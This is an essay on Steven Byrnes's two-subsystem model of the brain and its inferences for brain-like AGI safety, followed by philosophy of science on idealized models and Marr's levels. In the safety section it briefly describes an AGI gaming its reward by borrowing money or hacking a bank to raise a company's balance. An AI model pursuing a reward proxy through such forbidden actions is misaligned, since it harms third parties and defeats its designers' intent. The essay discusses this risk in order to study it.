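# What a rough model of the brain must get right to guide the safe design of AGI

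## The simplified brain model and the three conclusions drawn from it

Brain-like AGI safety is a branch of AI safety research that asks how people could safely use artificial general intelligence (AGI) whose learning and decision algorithms resemble the brain's in their main principles. AGI is AI that can learn and do roughly the full range of intellectual tasks that people can. Nobody has built brain-like AGI yet, so researchers reason from the brain, and because nobody fully understands the brain either, they use a simplified model of it.

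Steven Byrnes, a physicist who turned to AI safety, set out one influential model of this kind in *Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety*, an online series first published in 2022 and revised in January 2026. In his model, a large part of the brain learns nearly everything it contains, and a small, mostly innate part trains and directs it. He uses this model to draw conclusions about how programmers will build a brain-like AGI and what could go wrong. Many neuroscientists would say that the model is too simple. They are probably right, but the implications are less obvious than they seem.

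### Reinforcement learning in brief

The model uses terms from reinforcement learning, a family of methods for training a system by trial and error. The system, called the agent, acts in an environment. A reward function scores what happens, with higher numbers for better outcomes, and training adjusts the agent to do more of what has led to high scores. The same learning algorithm can become good at chess under one reward function and Go under another.

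Reward often comes late, long after the choices that earned it, so most agents also keep learned values: estimates of how much good will follow from a given situation, thing or plan. Take a mouse that runs from the door of a maze to a junction, and from the junction to a piece of cheese. Eating the cheese brings a reward of 1 and everything else brings 0. At the start, the door and the junction both have a learned value of 0. A standard method, temporal-difference learning, corrects the value of each place as the mouse leaves it (this version omits the usual discount for delay):

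new value = old value + learning rate × (reward + value of next place − old value)

With a learning rate of one half, the first run raises the junction's value to 0.5 and leaves the door's at 0. On the second run, the door's value rises to 0.25, because the junction after it now has some value, and the junction's rises to 0.75. After many runs, both are close to 1. The reward function hasn't changed and still gives no reward for standing at the door, but the mouse now treats the door as a good place to be. This difference between what the reward function rewards and what the agent values is important in what follows.

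If someone blocks the corridor, a mouse that has only these values must find a new route by trial and error. A world model is a learned means of predicting what is there and what the mouse's actions will lead to. A mouse that also has one can plan, which means trying out routes in the model and comparing the predicted results by their learned values before moving. An agent that combines planning with learning from reward does model-based reinforcement learning.

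### Two subsystems

Byrnes sorts the parts of the brain by whether they must learn something within the animal's lifetime before they are useful to it. He explains this criterion in the series' second post, *“Learning from scratch” in the brain*. A part that learns from scratch starts out producing signals that help the animal no more often than chance would. The same is true of an untrained artificial neural network with random weights, or a blank flash drive.

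The criterion allows plenty of innate structure. On this hypothesis, the genome can supply the learning rules, the large-scale wiring plan and settings such as how fast each region learns, but it does not supply useful content. Byrnes says that a different learning algorithm in each of fifty thousand patches of cortex would still meet the criterion, though he doubts that the cortex is like that.

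The parts of the brain that learn from scratch make up the Learning Subsystem. Byrnes assigns to it the whole cortex, the folded outer sheet of the brain, in which he includes the hippocampus and part of the amygdala. He adds the striatum, a set of deeper structures that work closely with the cortex, and the cerebellum, at the back of the head. The cortex and striatum make up about 80 percent of the human brain's volume and the cerebellum about 10 percent. Byrnes puts the total for the subsystem at over 90 percent. The rest is the Steering Subsystem, which consists mainly of the hypothalamus, a small region at the base of the brain that regulates things like hunger and body temperature, and the brainstem, which joins the brain to the spinal cord.

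In an early version of the model, he counted the thalamus and the pallidum as learning parts, which put the learning share at 96 percent. In 2024 he removed both from that group because the thalamus does several jobs and parts of the pallidum look to him like an extension of the brainstem. He also expects minor exceptions, perhaps a small nucleus on the learning side that does something useful without having learned it.

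In the third post, *Two subsystems*, Byrnes compares the steering part's circuits to what programmers call business logic, the special-case rules that fill commercial software. His made-up example is a tax program that attaches two particular forms whenever a company files in California or Texas, and another form when the ledger reaches 500,000. Such rules can't be derived from a general principle, so someone has to put each one in. He argues that the genome must hold many comparable rules for the animal's particular way of life. One rule gives a cold animal goosebumps. Another makes an under-nourished animal feel hungry, starts rewarding its cortex for getting food, cuts back on fertility and growth, and dulls its sense of pain.

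Some of these circuits act on their own. Mice have a brainstem circuit that detects a dark shape expanding overhead, which is often a diving bird, and it connects directly to another circuit that makes the mouse run. Other steering circuits train the Learning Subsystem, and Byrnes uses them to explain how broadly similar learning machinery can produce both humans and squirrels. The human brainstem might reward gaining social status, while the squirrel's might reward burying nuts in the fall. He admits that this is a simplification. He calls the parts of the brain's reward function that the genome specifies innate drives.

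The bird detector also shows why he thinks the Steering Subsystem needs its own senses. The visual cortex of an adult mouse may well contain neurons that respond to expanding dark shapes. But if the visual cortex learns from scratch, which neurons do this depends on the individual mouse's history, so the genome cannot specify a connection from those neurons to the running circuit. The detector has to be somewhere with a predictable layout, such as the superior colliculus, a brainstem structure that processes vision separately. The same reasoning applies to any abstract idea. Debt, popularity and soy sauce are concepts in the Learning Subsystem, and the Steering Subsystem cannot access them without some further mechanism.

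Byrnes proposes roughly the following mechanism. The cortex produces a thought, such as a plan to eat some candy. Circuits in the striatum and elsewhere, trained by past experience, translate the thought into predictions that innate circuitry can use, in this case that something sweet is coming and that the plan is good on the whole. The Steering Subsystem combines these predictions with its own information about pain, hunger and so on, and either accepts the learned evaluation or overrides it. A thought that scores well persists and begins to control behavior, while one that scores badly is replaced by another. Signals from the Steering Subsystem also keep training both the circuits that produce thoughts and the circuits that evaluate them. Neither subsystem is an agent in its own right, and Byrnes warns against imagining them as a wise learner at war with a primitive brute.

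In Asterisk's *The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience*, Adam Marblestone recalls proposing in 2016 that evolution had probably given the brain many specific cost functions (measures of error that training reduces), which might train different parts of the cortex. He presents Byrnes's two-part division as a more recent synthesis along the same lines.

### What "brain-like" means

Byrnes's rough test for whether an AGI is brain-like in the sense that matters here is whether its algorithm is a form of actor-critic model-based reinforcement learning, regardless of the hardware it runs on. "Actor-critic" means that one part of the system chooses what to do or think and a separate part evaluates the choice. In his account of the brain, the cortex is roughly the actor and the world model, and the striatum is roughly the critic.

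Byrnes uses these terms loosely. For him, it is enough that people can predict that jumping into a lake will make them wet, and that a child who touches a hot stove does not do it again. In textbook versions, reward usually depends on the state of the world and the agent's action, but he thinks reward in the brain also depends on what the animal is thinking. The label therefore covers many different possible systems, and he expects only that some of what he says will probably apply to any one of them. The label does not cover large language models, which he thinks get most of their ability from imitating human text.

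### The three inferences

Three conclusions about the design of AGI come out of this model.

1. **The reward inference:** a brain-like AGI will have a distinct reward function that its designers write, and that is not itself a product of the AGI's learning.
2. **The world-model inference:** a brain-like AGI will build its world model out of experience, starting from contents that are of no use, so its designers will neither write nor label what the model comes to contain.
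3. **The value inference:** a brain-like AGI's learned values will attach to concepts in its learned world model, so what it ends up wanting may differ from what its reward function rewards.

Each of these conclusions about machines rests on a claim about brains. The reward inference rests on Byrnes's view that all human desires, including those for compassion and justice, come directly or indirectly from innate drives centered on the hypothalamus and brainstem. The world-model inference rests on the hypothesis that the cortex and the regions that work with it learn from scratch. The value inference rests on the observation that someone can like football only once they have a concept of football. A person might enjoy something they have never conceived of if they came across it, but they cannot want it or plan for it beforehand.

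Byrnes extends the argument from brains to machines with an analogy from an earlier post, *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI*. The human genome corresponds to the source code for training a program to play PacMan, a lifetime's learning to the training run, and the way an adult thinks and acts to the trained program. Engineers write the source code, so they, rather than evolution, will determine the machine's innate drives. *New version of “Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety”* (2026), which announces the revised series, describes a "reward function slot" in the code that programmers can fill with anything they like.

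A claim about the brain and the conclusion about AGI drawn from it can be true or false independently. If anatomists found a patch of cortex that did something useful before any learning, Byrnes's claim about brains would need correcting, but engineers could still start their networks from random weights. Or his claim might be exactly right, and engineers might still choose to give their AGI a ready-made body of knowledge.

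### Why the inferences matter for safety

For Byrnes, the most important question in AGI safety is whether the AGI is trying to do something its makers did not intend. If the three inferences hold, this is hard to prevent. A programmer who wants an AGI to try to cure Alzheimer's disease, for example, has to write the reward function before the AGI knows anything. The code cannot refer to the AGI's concept of the disease, because that concept does not exist early in training and will later sit somewhere inside an enormous unlabeled structure that the AGI has built for itself. The programmer can reward some measurable stand-in and hope that the AGI comes to value the right concept as a result.

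Evolution was in the same position. Natural selection favors having many descendants, but no gene could attach a good feeling to that idea, because the idea has no fixed location in the brain and some people never acquire it. Natural selection instead worked through substitutes such as hunger.

Byrnes also expects developers to fill the slot with whatever drives general intelligence requires, probably including some form of curiosity, at least early in training. He does not expect them to include human social instincts by default. Nobody knows exactly how those instincts work, and high-functioning sociopaths, who lack some of them, are evidence that intelligence doesn't require them. He expects developers instead to invent drives to suit the task, such as a reward for increasing a company's bank balance. That reward would work well until the AGI became capable enough to raise the balance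 by borrowing money or hacking into the bank. He considers it an open problem what code would reliably produce an AGI that cares about people. His forecast depends on the habits of AI developers at least as much as on neuroscience, so someone could accept the whole brain model and still expect developers to choose better drives.

### The objection that the brain is not so cleanly divided

The model will remind many neuroscientists of the "triune brain", a theory that Paul MacLean and Carl Sagan popularized in the 1960s and 1970s, in which a mammalian neocortex sits on top of an older emotional brain and a still older reptilian one. That theory is wrong about both anatomy and evolution. Byrnes acknowledges the resemblance but rejects the theory's evolutionary history, holding that the earliest vertebrates already had simple versions of both subsystems.

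The more serious complaint is that learning and innate structure mix on both sides of Byrnes's line. He accepts part of this. The mouse hypothalamus, for example, contains a connection that strengthens as the animal wins fights and makes it more aggressive. Byrnes classes this as an adjustable setting, closer to a counter in a video game than to a system that learns from scratch. On the cortical side, a critical commenter on *“Learning from scratch” in the brain* pointed out that neurons in the visual cortex respond selectively to lines at particular angles even in animals that have never seen anything, because experimenters sewed their eyelids shut. The same commenter asked when a growing brain could count as "initialized" at all: when the first synapses form, at birth, or when the senses begin to send signals?

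Byrnes asked instead whether future code that does the same useful things as the neocortex, and for the same reasons, might be a learning-from-scratch algorithm. The reader agreed that it might, and doubted that what evolution had built into the cortex was strictly necessary, but still objected to the biological claim.

That exchange is odd if the model has to be accepted or rejected as a whole. Byrnes has sometimes described it that way, writing that if his neuroscience turns out to be baloney, the safety work he built on it should go too. But any model of the brain simple enough to reason with will contain idealizations, assumptions that its author knows or suspects to be false, and a list of its errors does not show which of them the conclusions depend on. Which errors in the two-subsystem model would change what follows about an AGI's reward function, its world model or its values?

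## When a false model supports a true conclusion

Scientists often draw true conclusions from models they know are false. Physicists treat the Earth as a single point when they calculate its orbit around the Sun, and population biologists assume that a species has infinitely many members. Philosophers of science disagree about what justifies this reasoning, and their arguments help in deciding how far to trust a rough model of the brain.

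Knuuttila and Morgan (2019) explain in *Deidealization* that, on the usual view, an abstract description is partial but true as far as it goes, while an idealized one shows a thing as different from what people know or assume it to be. An approximation is a nearly correct statement, such as the rule that the sine of a small angle equals the angle itself. The two-subsystem model contains all three. It leaves out the brain's blood supply, which is an abstraction. Its figure of over 90 percent for the Learning Subsystem's share of the brain is an approximation. Its rule that everything in that subsystem learns from scratch is an idealization when stated without the minor exceptions that Byrnes expects.

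A wildly false assumption can still produce a good approximation. The ideal gas law follows from assuming that a gas consists of points that don't interact. No gas does, but the law describes most gases fairly well. Angela Potochnik's *Idealization and Many Aims* therefore distinguishes idealizations from the representations that people build with them.

### The same assumption in a large vessel and a small one

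That law is the ideal gas law, PV = nRT, where P is pressure, V is volume, n is the amount of gas in moles, T is temperature and R is a constant. It assumes that molecules take up no room and exert no forces on each other. The van der Waals equation corrects both assumptions. For one mole, it gives:

P = RT / (V − b) − a / V²

Here b is the volume that the molecules make unavailable to each other, and a is the strength of their attraction, which lowers the pressure on the walls. When a and b are zero, the equation reduces to the ideal gas law.

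For one mole of carbon dioxide (about 44 grams) at 350 K (77 °C), using liters and atmospheres, RT is 28.72, a is about 3.59 and b is about 0.0427.

| Volume | Ideal gas law | Van der Waals | Ideal law too high by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 liters | 1.149 atm | 1.145 atm | 0.3% |
| 1 liter | 28.7 atm | 26.4 atm | 9% |
| 0.1 liters | 287 atm | 142 atm | about 100% |

The assumptions are exactly as false in the first row as in the last. In 25 liters, though, the molecules are so far apart that their size and attraction hardly matter, while in 0.1 liters b alone amounts to 43 percent of the space. Sullivan and Khalifa (2019), in *Idealizations and Understanding*, show the general reason with a more accurate equation:

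PV / RT = 1 + B/V + C/V² + …

B accounts for interactions between pairs of molecules, C for interactions among three, and so on. The ideal gas law keeps only the first term, 1. With the constants above, B/V is about −0.003 in the large vessel and −0.82 in the small one, so the neglected part grows from negligible to nearly as large as the term the law keeps.

How much this matters also depends on the question. Both equations give the right answer if someone only wants to know whether the small vessel holds more than 100 atmospheres. Byrnes's conclusions about AGI are closer to that kind of answer than to an exact pressure.

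### Why people assume things they know are false

Michael Weisberg distinguished three kinds of idealization in 2007, and *Hypothetical Pattern Idealization and Explanatory Models* (Rohwer and Rice, 2013) explains them clearly. Galilean idealization uses a false assumption to make a hard problem manageable. Galileo wanted to know how bodies fall without resistance. He couldn't remove all resistance, so he studied cases with as little as possible and assumed that the result would hold with none. The false assumption is no longer needed once someone can produce a vacuum or do the full calculation.

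Minimalist idealization keeps only the causes that make a difference to what needs explaining, and better computers are no reason to give it up. Under Boyle's law, for example, the pressure of a gas times its volume stays constant at a fixed temperature. Scientists usually explain this by assuming that the molecules never collide. They do collide, but including the collisions would not change the prediction at low pressure.

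Multiple-models idealization uses several incompatible models because no single one does everything well. The US National Weather Service, for example, uses three such models because it has found that this gives the most accurate forecasts.

The two-subsystem model is mostly minimalist, since Byrnes keeps the features of the brain that he thinks matter for AGI. It's also partly Galilean, because it leaves out the circuits behind human social instincts. A better model would include them, but nobody knows them well enough to write them down.

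Weisberg's main example of the minimalist approach is the work of Michael Strevens, who divides an idealized model into a true part, which describes the factors that make a difference to the outcome, and a false part, which marks the factors that don't. On this view, a physicist who assumes that molecules never collide is telling the reader that collisions are irrelevant to Boyle's law. Whether a factor is relevant depends on how exact the answer has to be. *Idealisations in Economics*, a post on the blog Crooked Timber, uses Strevens's example to point out that a factor can affect the exact value of something without affecting its approximate value.

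Mehmet Elgin and Elliott Sober offer a more practical definition, on which an idealization is harmless if correcting it would make little difference to the predicted effect. But applying this definition requires someone to correct the idealization, or at least estimate the result of doing so. Collin Rice (2018), in *Idealized Models, Holistic Distortions, and Universality*, adds that scientists usually introduce their false assumptions before they know which features of the system are relevant. Their decision to ignore collisions, for example, is therefore not evidence that collisions are irrelevant.

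Rohwer and Rice think Weisberg's list needs a fourth kind, for models that describe no particular system. Their example is the Hawk-Dove game, which John Maynard Smith and George Price used to study why animals so often hold back in fights. Two animals want a resource worth V. Hawks fight until they win or get hurt, and an injury does harm C, which is greater than V. Doves only display, and retreat if attacked. Two hawks get (V − C)/2 each on average, a hawk facing a dove gets all of V, and two doves share it. Hawks do well while they are rare, but as they become common they keep injuring each other. The population settles when the share of hawks is V/C, because both types then do equally well. If V is 2 and C is 10, one animal in five is a hawk.

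The game assumes an infinite population that reproduces asexually and pairs off at random. These assumptions were good enough for Maynard Smith and Price, who wanted to know whether selection acting on individuals *could* produce restraint without selection between groups. Showing that it did so in red deer would take much more. The value inference is partly a claim about what could happen, since it holds that an AGI's wants may differ from what its reward function rewards. A model that is wrong about many things can support that claim, but not an estimate of how often the two will differ or by how much.

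### When several false models agree

In *The Strategy of Model Building in Population Biology* (1966), Richard Levins wanted a way to tell whether a result came from the biology in a model or from the model's simplifications. Everyone knows that the distances on a map mean something and the colors are arbitrary, but users of mathematical models often don't know which features are arbitrary. Levins proposed treating the same problem with several models that simplify it differently. He wrote that "our truth is the intersection of independent lies," and if the models led to similar results, he called the shared result a robust theorem.

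One of his robust theorems, that species in an uncertain environment evolve to live in a broad range of conditions, held in all three of his models. The first had two possible environments, and all types of animal had the same tolerance for conditions that didn't suit them. The second had a continuous range of environments, and the tolerance could take any shape as long as its total stayed fixed. In both, he worked out what would be best for the population and ignored genetics, so he built the third around a single gene with two variants.

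He also gave an example of a theorem that is not robust, and it is the more useful of the two here. A standard equation for population growth is:

dx/dt = rx(K − x)/K

Here x is the size of the population, r is its natural rate of increase and K is the number of animals the environment can support, which changes with conditions. The equation implies that species with a higher r have smaller populations on average, as does a different model with many species of predator and prey. But the result depends on an unintended feature of both models, which is that a high r also makes the population crash faster when there are too many animals. The result can even reverse if outside predators eat a fixed fraction p of the animals. With K held at 1,000 and p at 0.1, the population settles at 500 when r is 0.2 and at 800 when r is 0.5.

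The agreement between the two models was therefore very weak evidence, because they shared the assumption that produced the result. William Wimsatt extended the idea of robustness from models to measurements and other kinds of evidence, and he too held that robustness depends on whether the different routes to a conclusion are independent. If ten models of the brain all borrow from the same reinforcement learning textbook, their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between two independent models.

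Orzack and Sober (1993), in *A Critical Assessment of Levins's The Strategy of Model Building in Population Biology*, objected that if one of the models is true, whatever they all imply is true, but if they are all false, it isn't clear why their agreement should count for anything. According to Potochnik's *The Diverse Aims of Science*, Jay Odenbaugh and Anna Alexandrova similarly argue that until someone has removed every idealization, only background knowledge can support the claim that a model identifies a real cause.

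As a point of logic, this seems right. Levins's method can't prove a conclusion, but it can show that the conclusion doesn't depend on the assumptions he varied. A critic then has to look for the fault in the assumptions the models share. That is still progress, especially if he varied the assumptions people had most reason to doubt.

### Putting the complications back

In 1985, Ernan McMullin suggested a more direct approach, which philosophers call de-idealization. Scientists gradually add the missing complications back to the model and check whether the result still holds. John Earman later stated a strict version of the principle behind this, that an effect is not genuine if it disappears when the idealizations are removed.

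Knuuttila and Morgan warn that modelers can rarely de-idealize a model by reversing the original simplification. Modelers often start with a simple model, so they never had a complete description to return to. They may have assumed that a factor was absent, too small to matter, or present but constant, and each assumption needs a different correction. Factors can also interact, so adding one changes the effects of the others.

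Correcting only one of a model's errors can make its answer worse, as the carbon dioxide in the small vessel shows. The ideal gas law gives 287 atmospheres, and the van der Waals equation, which corrects for both the size of the molecules and the attraction between them, gives 142. Correcting only for size raises the answer to about 501, which is much worse than the original. Correcting only for attraction lowers it to about −72, which makes no sense for a gas. The two errors partly cancel, so the model improves only when both are corrected together. Similarly, if a critic corrects one assumption in the brain model and a conclusion fails, it may be because the correction exposed another error that the assumption had partly cancelled.

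Potochnik doubts that science works by de-idealization. In a 2017 book she called idealizations rampant and unchecked, meaning that scientists use them everywhere and put little effort into removing them or even controlling their influence. Physicists, for example, still use the ideal gas law even though they have the van der Waals equation. She defends the practice, arguing in *Abandoning Veritism* that such idealizations help people understand the world because they are false. A simple model of cooperation assumes that strategies spread in proportion to their success, and it reveals a pattern common to bacteria and governments. Adding the true genetics of one species of bacterium would hide that pattern.

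Sullivan and Khalifa reply that the falsehood is only a convenience and that the approximately true parts of the model support the conclusion. They imagine people who can grasp that Einstein's IQ is irrelevant to the behavior of gases only by pretending that gas particles are a community that has banished Einstein. The story leads them to a truth but gives them no reason to believe it. Likewise, the assumption that gas molecules don't interact is no reason to believe that interactions are irrelevant, because it would have implied this even if they had mattered.

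This dispute matters less for an engineer than it may seem to. Both sides want the model to be accurate enough for its purpose, and Potochnik says explicitly that which falsehoods are acceptable depends on that purpose. Assuming an infinite population is fine for studying natural selection but useless for studying genetic drift, the random change in gene frequencies in finite populations, because the assumption removes drift altogether. But an unchecked idealization may leave a scientist with a poor explanation, while an engineer may build on a conclusion that the idealization produced.

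Rice's objection is more fundamental, because if he is right, people often can't check the assumptions one at a time. In *Models Don't Decompose That Way*, he argues that many defenses of idealized models assume that the real system divides into features that matter and features that don't, and that the model divides correspondingly into accurate parts and false ones. Rice thinks that many good models can't be divided this way. One of his examples represents a fluid as point particles that hop around a hexagonal grid in six directions. Real fluids have no grid, their molecules aren't points, and they don't follow the model's collision rules, yet the model reproduces many of the large-scale patterns of real flow.

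Another of his examples concerns eiders, sea ducks that dive for mussels in the Arctic. They do much of their diving at the start and end of the tidal cycle, when strong currents mean they gain the least energy from it. Biologists divided the 372-minute cycle into one-minute steps and calculated when a duck should dive, float or rest on the ice to gain the most energy. Once they included the time it takes to digest mussels, the best schedule matched what the ducks do. But models of this type assume infinite populations, asexual reproduction and selection pressures that never change. These assumptions are wrong about natural selection, the process that the model uses to explain the ducks' behavior.

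Rice suggests that such models can work because of universality, the fact that physically very different systems sometimes show the same large-scale behavior. If the model and the real system belong to the same group of such systems, most of their differences don't matter. Appealing to universality is an alternative to checking each assumption, but it needs its own evidence. If the line between learning and steering gives a distorted picture of the brain as a whole, the details Byrnes got right aren't enough to support his conclusions. We would also need reason to think that brains, and machines built on similar principles, behave alike in the relevant respect despite the distortion.

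### Partial checks

*De-Idealizing De-Idealization* (Luo and Chua, February 2026) agrees with the critics that nobody can compare a model with a complete description of reality, but argues that nobody needs to. Researchers only need to show that the model is close, in the respects that matter, to a more realistic description, even if that description is also partly false. For example, a stick figure is close enough to a person for studying how arms and legs swing in walking, but useless for studying facial expressions.

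They describe three kinds of check, with examples from physics. In an intra-model check, someone varies a quantity that the simple model fixed. The van der Waals equation does this for the ideal gas law, and shows that the law works at low pressure and high temperature. The check still works even though the equation treats molecules as featureless hard spheres.

An inter-model check involves looking for the same feature in a different family of models. The first models of black holes assumed perfect symmetry, and they implied that each black hole contains a singularity, a place where the theory breaks down. Many physicists suspected that the symmetry assumption had produced the singularity. Roger Penrose and Stephen Hawking then proved that singularities arise without it, given certain other conditions, including the presence of a "trapped surface". Nobody knew whether such surfaces could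 form, but that question was easier to examine than the original doubt. Later mathematical work showed that they form under quite general conditions.

In a measurement check, scientists refine a model repeatedly and see whether its predictions keep getting closer to what they observe. Niels Bohr's 1913 model of the hydrogen atom has an electron orbiting a nucleus that never moves. It correctly predicted the first three figures of the Rydberg constant, which determines the colors of light that hydrogen emits. Arnold Sommerfeld then added the effects of relativity, and the improved model also predicted fine details of hydrogen's spectrum. At that point physicists had good reason to use the model for hydrogen, although nobody knew what was inside a proton. But when they made new kinds of measurement, they found discrepancies that no refinement removed, so they gave the model up except as a first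 approximation for hydrogen.

Rice could answer that Luo and Chua chose cases where physicists already had excellent theories to compare with. Neuroscience has fewer such theories. Researchers can also only partly check the three inferences by measurement. They can measure brains and existing AI systems, but nobody can yet observe a brain-like AGI, so the step from those to brain-like AGI still relies on comparing models with each other.

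### A test in four steps

These ideas can be combined into a test for any conclusion that someone draws from a false model.

1. **State the conclusion**, no more exactly than its use requires. "The pressure is over 100 atmospheres" survives errors that "the pressure is 287 atmospheres" doesn't.
2. **List the assumptions that the argument for it uses.** The model will contain many others, and errors in those don't matter here.
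3. **Replace each of these assumptions with its realistic rivals**, first separately and then together, because errors can cancel. The rivals should not all share the same doubtful assumption.
4. **See whether the conclusion survives.** If it fails under one rival, it is only as credible as the assumption that this rival replaced.

The second step rules out some criticisms of the two-subsystem model. For example, none of the three inferences depends on the Learning Subsystem's share of the brain, so Byrnes's revision of that figure left them all unchanged. Other criticisms concern assumptions that an inference does depend on, and those need the third step. It helps to know whether the assumption is about what the brain achieves, the algorithm that achieves it, or the tissue that runs the algorithm, a distinction from the neuroscientist David Marr.

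A conclusion that passes may still be false, because all the rival models may share an unnoticed mistake. How much this matters depends on how the conclusion will be used, so safety engineers have to ask what harm an error could do. An engineer who uses the ideal gas law to choose the wall thickness of the 0.1-liter vessel will design for 287 atmospheres when the true pressure is nearer 142, and will waste some steel. If a colleague relies on the same predicted pressure to drive an emergency brake, the brake will get about half the force it needs.

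The three inferences can be used in both of these ways. Suppose developers believe the value inference and take extra care to check what an AGI wants. If the inference is wrong, they have lost time and money, and perhaps neglected some other danger. Now suppose they believe the reward inference and conclude that they can control an AGI because they will write its reward function. If they are wrong, they may find out only after the AGI is running. The second use needs much stronger evidence than the first, even though both rely on the same model of the brain.

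## Function, algorithm and anatomy: what kind of division is claimed

Some objections to the two-subsystem model are about where Byrnes divides the brain anatomically. AI software has no equivalent anatomy. A reward function and a neural network can run on the same chip, microseconds apart, and still be distinct parts of the program. So it matters whether the model divides the brain by anatomy, algorithm or function.

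### Marr's three levels

In *Vision*, Marr (1982) argued that people need to understand an information-processing system at three levels: what it computes and why, what algorithm it uses, and what physical form that algorithm takes. His best-known example is a cash register. *Marr's Levels of Analysis*, a University of Edinburgh course page, explains the example at each level.

The top level is what the register computes and why. It adds, because the rules of addition match what people expect of a bill. Buying nothing costs nothing, the order of the items doesn't matter, paying for them in two piles doesn't change the total, and returning an item cancels its price. The middle level is the procedure. To add $3.47 and $2.85, the register can start from the right. 7 and 5 make 12, so it writes 2 and carries 1, then 4, 8 and the carried 1 make 13, and so on to $6.32. A register that works in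 binary reaches the same total by different steps. The bottom level is the hardware that carries out the procedure, which could be transistors, gears or a child with a pencil.

Proving that a cash register has no gears doesn't prove that it can't add. Marr made a similar point about the eye. He compared a formula for the first filtering of an image, a slice of retina that he believed does roughly this filtering, and a silicon chip that engineers had built to do it at television speed. He considered all three similar at the most general level of description.

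### Three readings of the model

On the *map reading*, the two subsystems are sets of brain regions. One consists of the hypothalamus and brainstem, and the other of the cortex, striatum and cerebellum.

On the *algorithm reading*, the division is between two kinds of procedure, one that learns from scratch and one that has its useful contents from the start. Byrnes suggests asking whether a procedure would work better if it were scaled up. A learning algorithm probably would. He can't see what scaling up would mean for the fight-counting connection in the mouse hypothalamus.

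On the *role reading*, one part supplies the standard and the other changes to meet it. Byrnes illustrates this with a made-up bird whose brainstem can judge whether a song is good but has no instructions for singing one. A learning algorithm tries out sounds and keeps those the brainstem rates highly. The example has some basis in fact, since researchers have found dopamine neurons in the songbird brainstem that send what look like reward signals for song quality specifically to the system that controls singing.

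Byrnes claims more than one kind of division. In *“Learning from scratch” in the brain*, he describes his hypothesis as a claim that "certain types of algorithms are only in certain parts of the brain," which divides the brain by both algorithm and anatomy. He also divides it by function when he says that the innate parts train the rest.

The readings usually give the same answer, but they differ on the striatum. As the critic, the striatum evaluates, but it is on the learning side of the map and had to learn how to evaluate. The role reading must therefore refer to the final standard, the signal that corrects the critic, rather than to every act of evaluation. For the mouse in the maze, the learned value of the junction helps set the value of the door, but the cheese eventually corrects both.

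With that repair, it's possible to say what each inference depends on:

- The reward inference depends on the role reading. There has to be a scoring rule that training doesn't write, and its location is irrelevant.
- The world-model inference depends on the algorithm reading. It could hold even for a machine that learned only to predict and had no reward at all.
- The value inference depends on both, because it concerns a mismatch between a scoring rule and concepts that didn't exist when someone wrote the rule.

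None of the three depends on the anatomical map, but the map still matters as evidence, because much of Byrnes's case that brains work this way comes from anatomy.

### Cases that don't sort neatly

A reader once asked Byrnes whether curiosity might come from the way the cortex and its neighbors are organized, and not from the hypothalamus and brainstem at all. Suppose that an agent's reward follows this rule:

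reward = reward from other drives + w × prediction error

The prediction error measures how much events differed from what the learned world model predicted, and w is a fixed number. If w is 0.1, a new sight that produces an error of 10 earns the agent 1 point for curiosity. Once the agent has learned what to expect and the error has fallen to 1, the same sight earns 0.1 points, although the rule hasn't changed.

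This is a problem for the map, because the cortex now supplies part of the reward. It's much less of a problem for the role reading, which treats the prediction error as an input to the scoring rule, like blood sugar. The reward inference would be in doubt only if the agent could learn its own w, because training would then change part of the rule used to train it. Even with a fixed w, though, designers who write the rule can't work out what it will reward without knowing what the agent has already learned.

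Byrnes replied that "reducing prediction error" can mean two things. One is that the cortex adjusts itself to predict better, which it certainly does. The other is that people *want* fewer surprises, which would make w negative. He left open whether this is true. An animal with only that motive could spend all day in a dark room, which people don't do, but people do sometimes dislike being confused.

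Signals from the cortex feed into the brainstem's calculation of reward, so some circuitry has to determine their effect. He conceded that if the crucial part is a connection from a point in the cortex to a point in the brainstem, it's "a little bit arbitrary" which of the two it belongs to. In the cases he has seen, he finds it more sensible to count it with the brainstem and hypothalamus.

The connection's name may be arbitrary, but experiments can test whether experience changes its strength and, if so, which signal drives the change. The connection is part of the reward function if the genome fixes its strength, and it carries a learned value if reward trains it.

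Some regions do both jobs. The superior colliculus, which contains the mouse's innate bird detector, also keeps its maps of sights, sounds and eye movements aligned, and corrects the alignment when an animal wears prism glasses. Byrnes guesses that this might take as few as eight adjustable numbers, so he counts it as a setting. He accepts that there is a gray area in principle. Parts of the pallidum could go on either side, depending on where one draws the line between a learning algorithm and its inputs and outputs.

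A designer doesn't need to worry about any of this. A region with two jobs would be a problem for the role reading only if nobody could separate the jobs even in principle. That could happen, for instance, if the same connections stored both what the animal knows and what counts as good for it, and every experience changed both.

Byrnes doesn't know whether a songbird's standard for a good song is innate or learned by listening to adults. If it is learned, the genome supplies only a rule like "sing as they do", and a chick that grows up among bad singers will practice toward a bad song. The standard would still be separate from the practice, but it would have learned content. Similarly, if designers rewarded an AGI for matching human examples, they would write the rule, but the examples would determine much of what it rewarded.

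### What was wrong with the triune brain

MacLean's theory also divided the brain into regions and assigned each a function, so its failure is a relevant warning. *The Brain Is Adaptive Not Triune* (Steffen, Hedges and Matheson, 2022) quotes his description of three "interconnected biological computers", each with its own intelligence, subjectivity and memory. He assigned movement and basic life functions to the oldest, emotion to the next, and reasoning to the newest.

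Critics find two separate faults in MacLean's layered picture of the brain, one of which is its account of evolution. Evolution didn't stack new structures on old ones, because all vertebrates share the same basic brain regions and differ mostly in their proportions. Similarly, an elephant's trunk is a modified snout, not a new organ. MacLean placed the basal ganglia, a group of structures that includes the striatum, in his reptilian layer, but Scientific American's *Revenge of the Lizard Brain* points out that the earliest jawed fish already had them. According to *Your Brain Is Not an Onion With a Tiny Reptile Inside*, neurobiologists discredited the layered picture long ago, though psychology textbooks still repeat it.

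MacLean also wrongly treated the brain's layers as independent. Emotional responses involve the cortex and brainstem as well as his "emotional" layer, and the hippocampus, which he put in that layer, is mainly important for memory.

Byrnes avoids the first fault, since he dates both subsystems to the earliest vertebrates and perhaps much further back. Fruit flies send smell signals both to a learning structure called the mushroom body, which may share an ancestor with the cortex, and to the lateral horn, which he puts on the innate side. In his account, the later changes were mostly in size. The telencephalon, which is mostly cortex and striatum, makes up 22 percent of a frog's brain, 45 percent of a crocodile's and 87 percent of a human's. Some parrots reach 77 percent, close to the chimpanzee's 79, so the figures don't show a single progression from reptile to human either.

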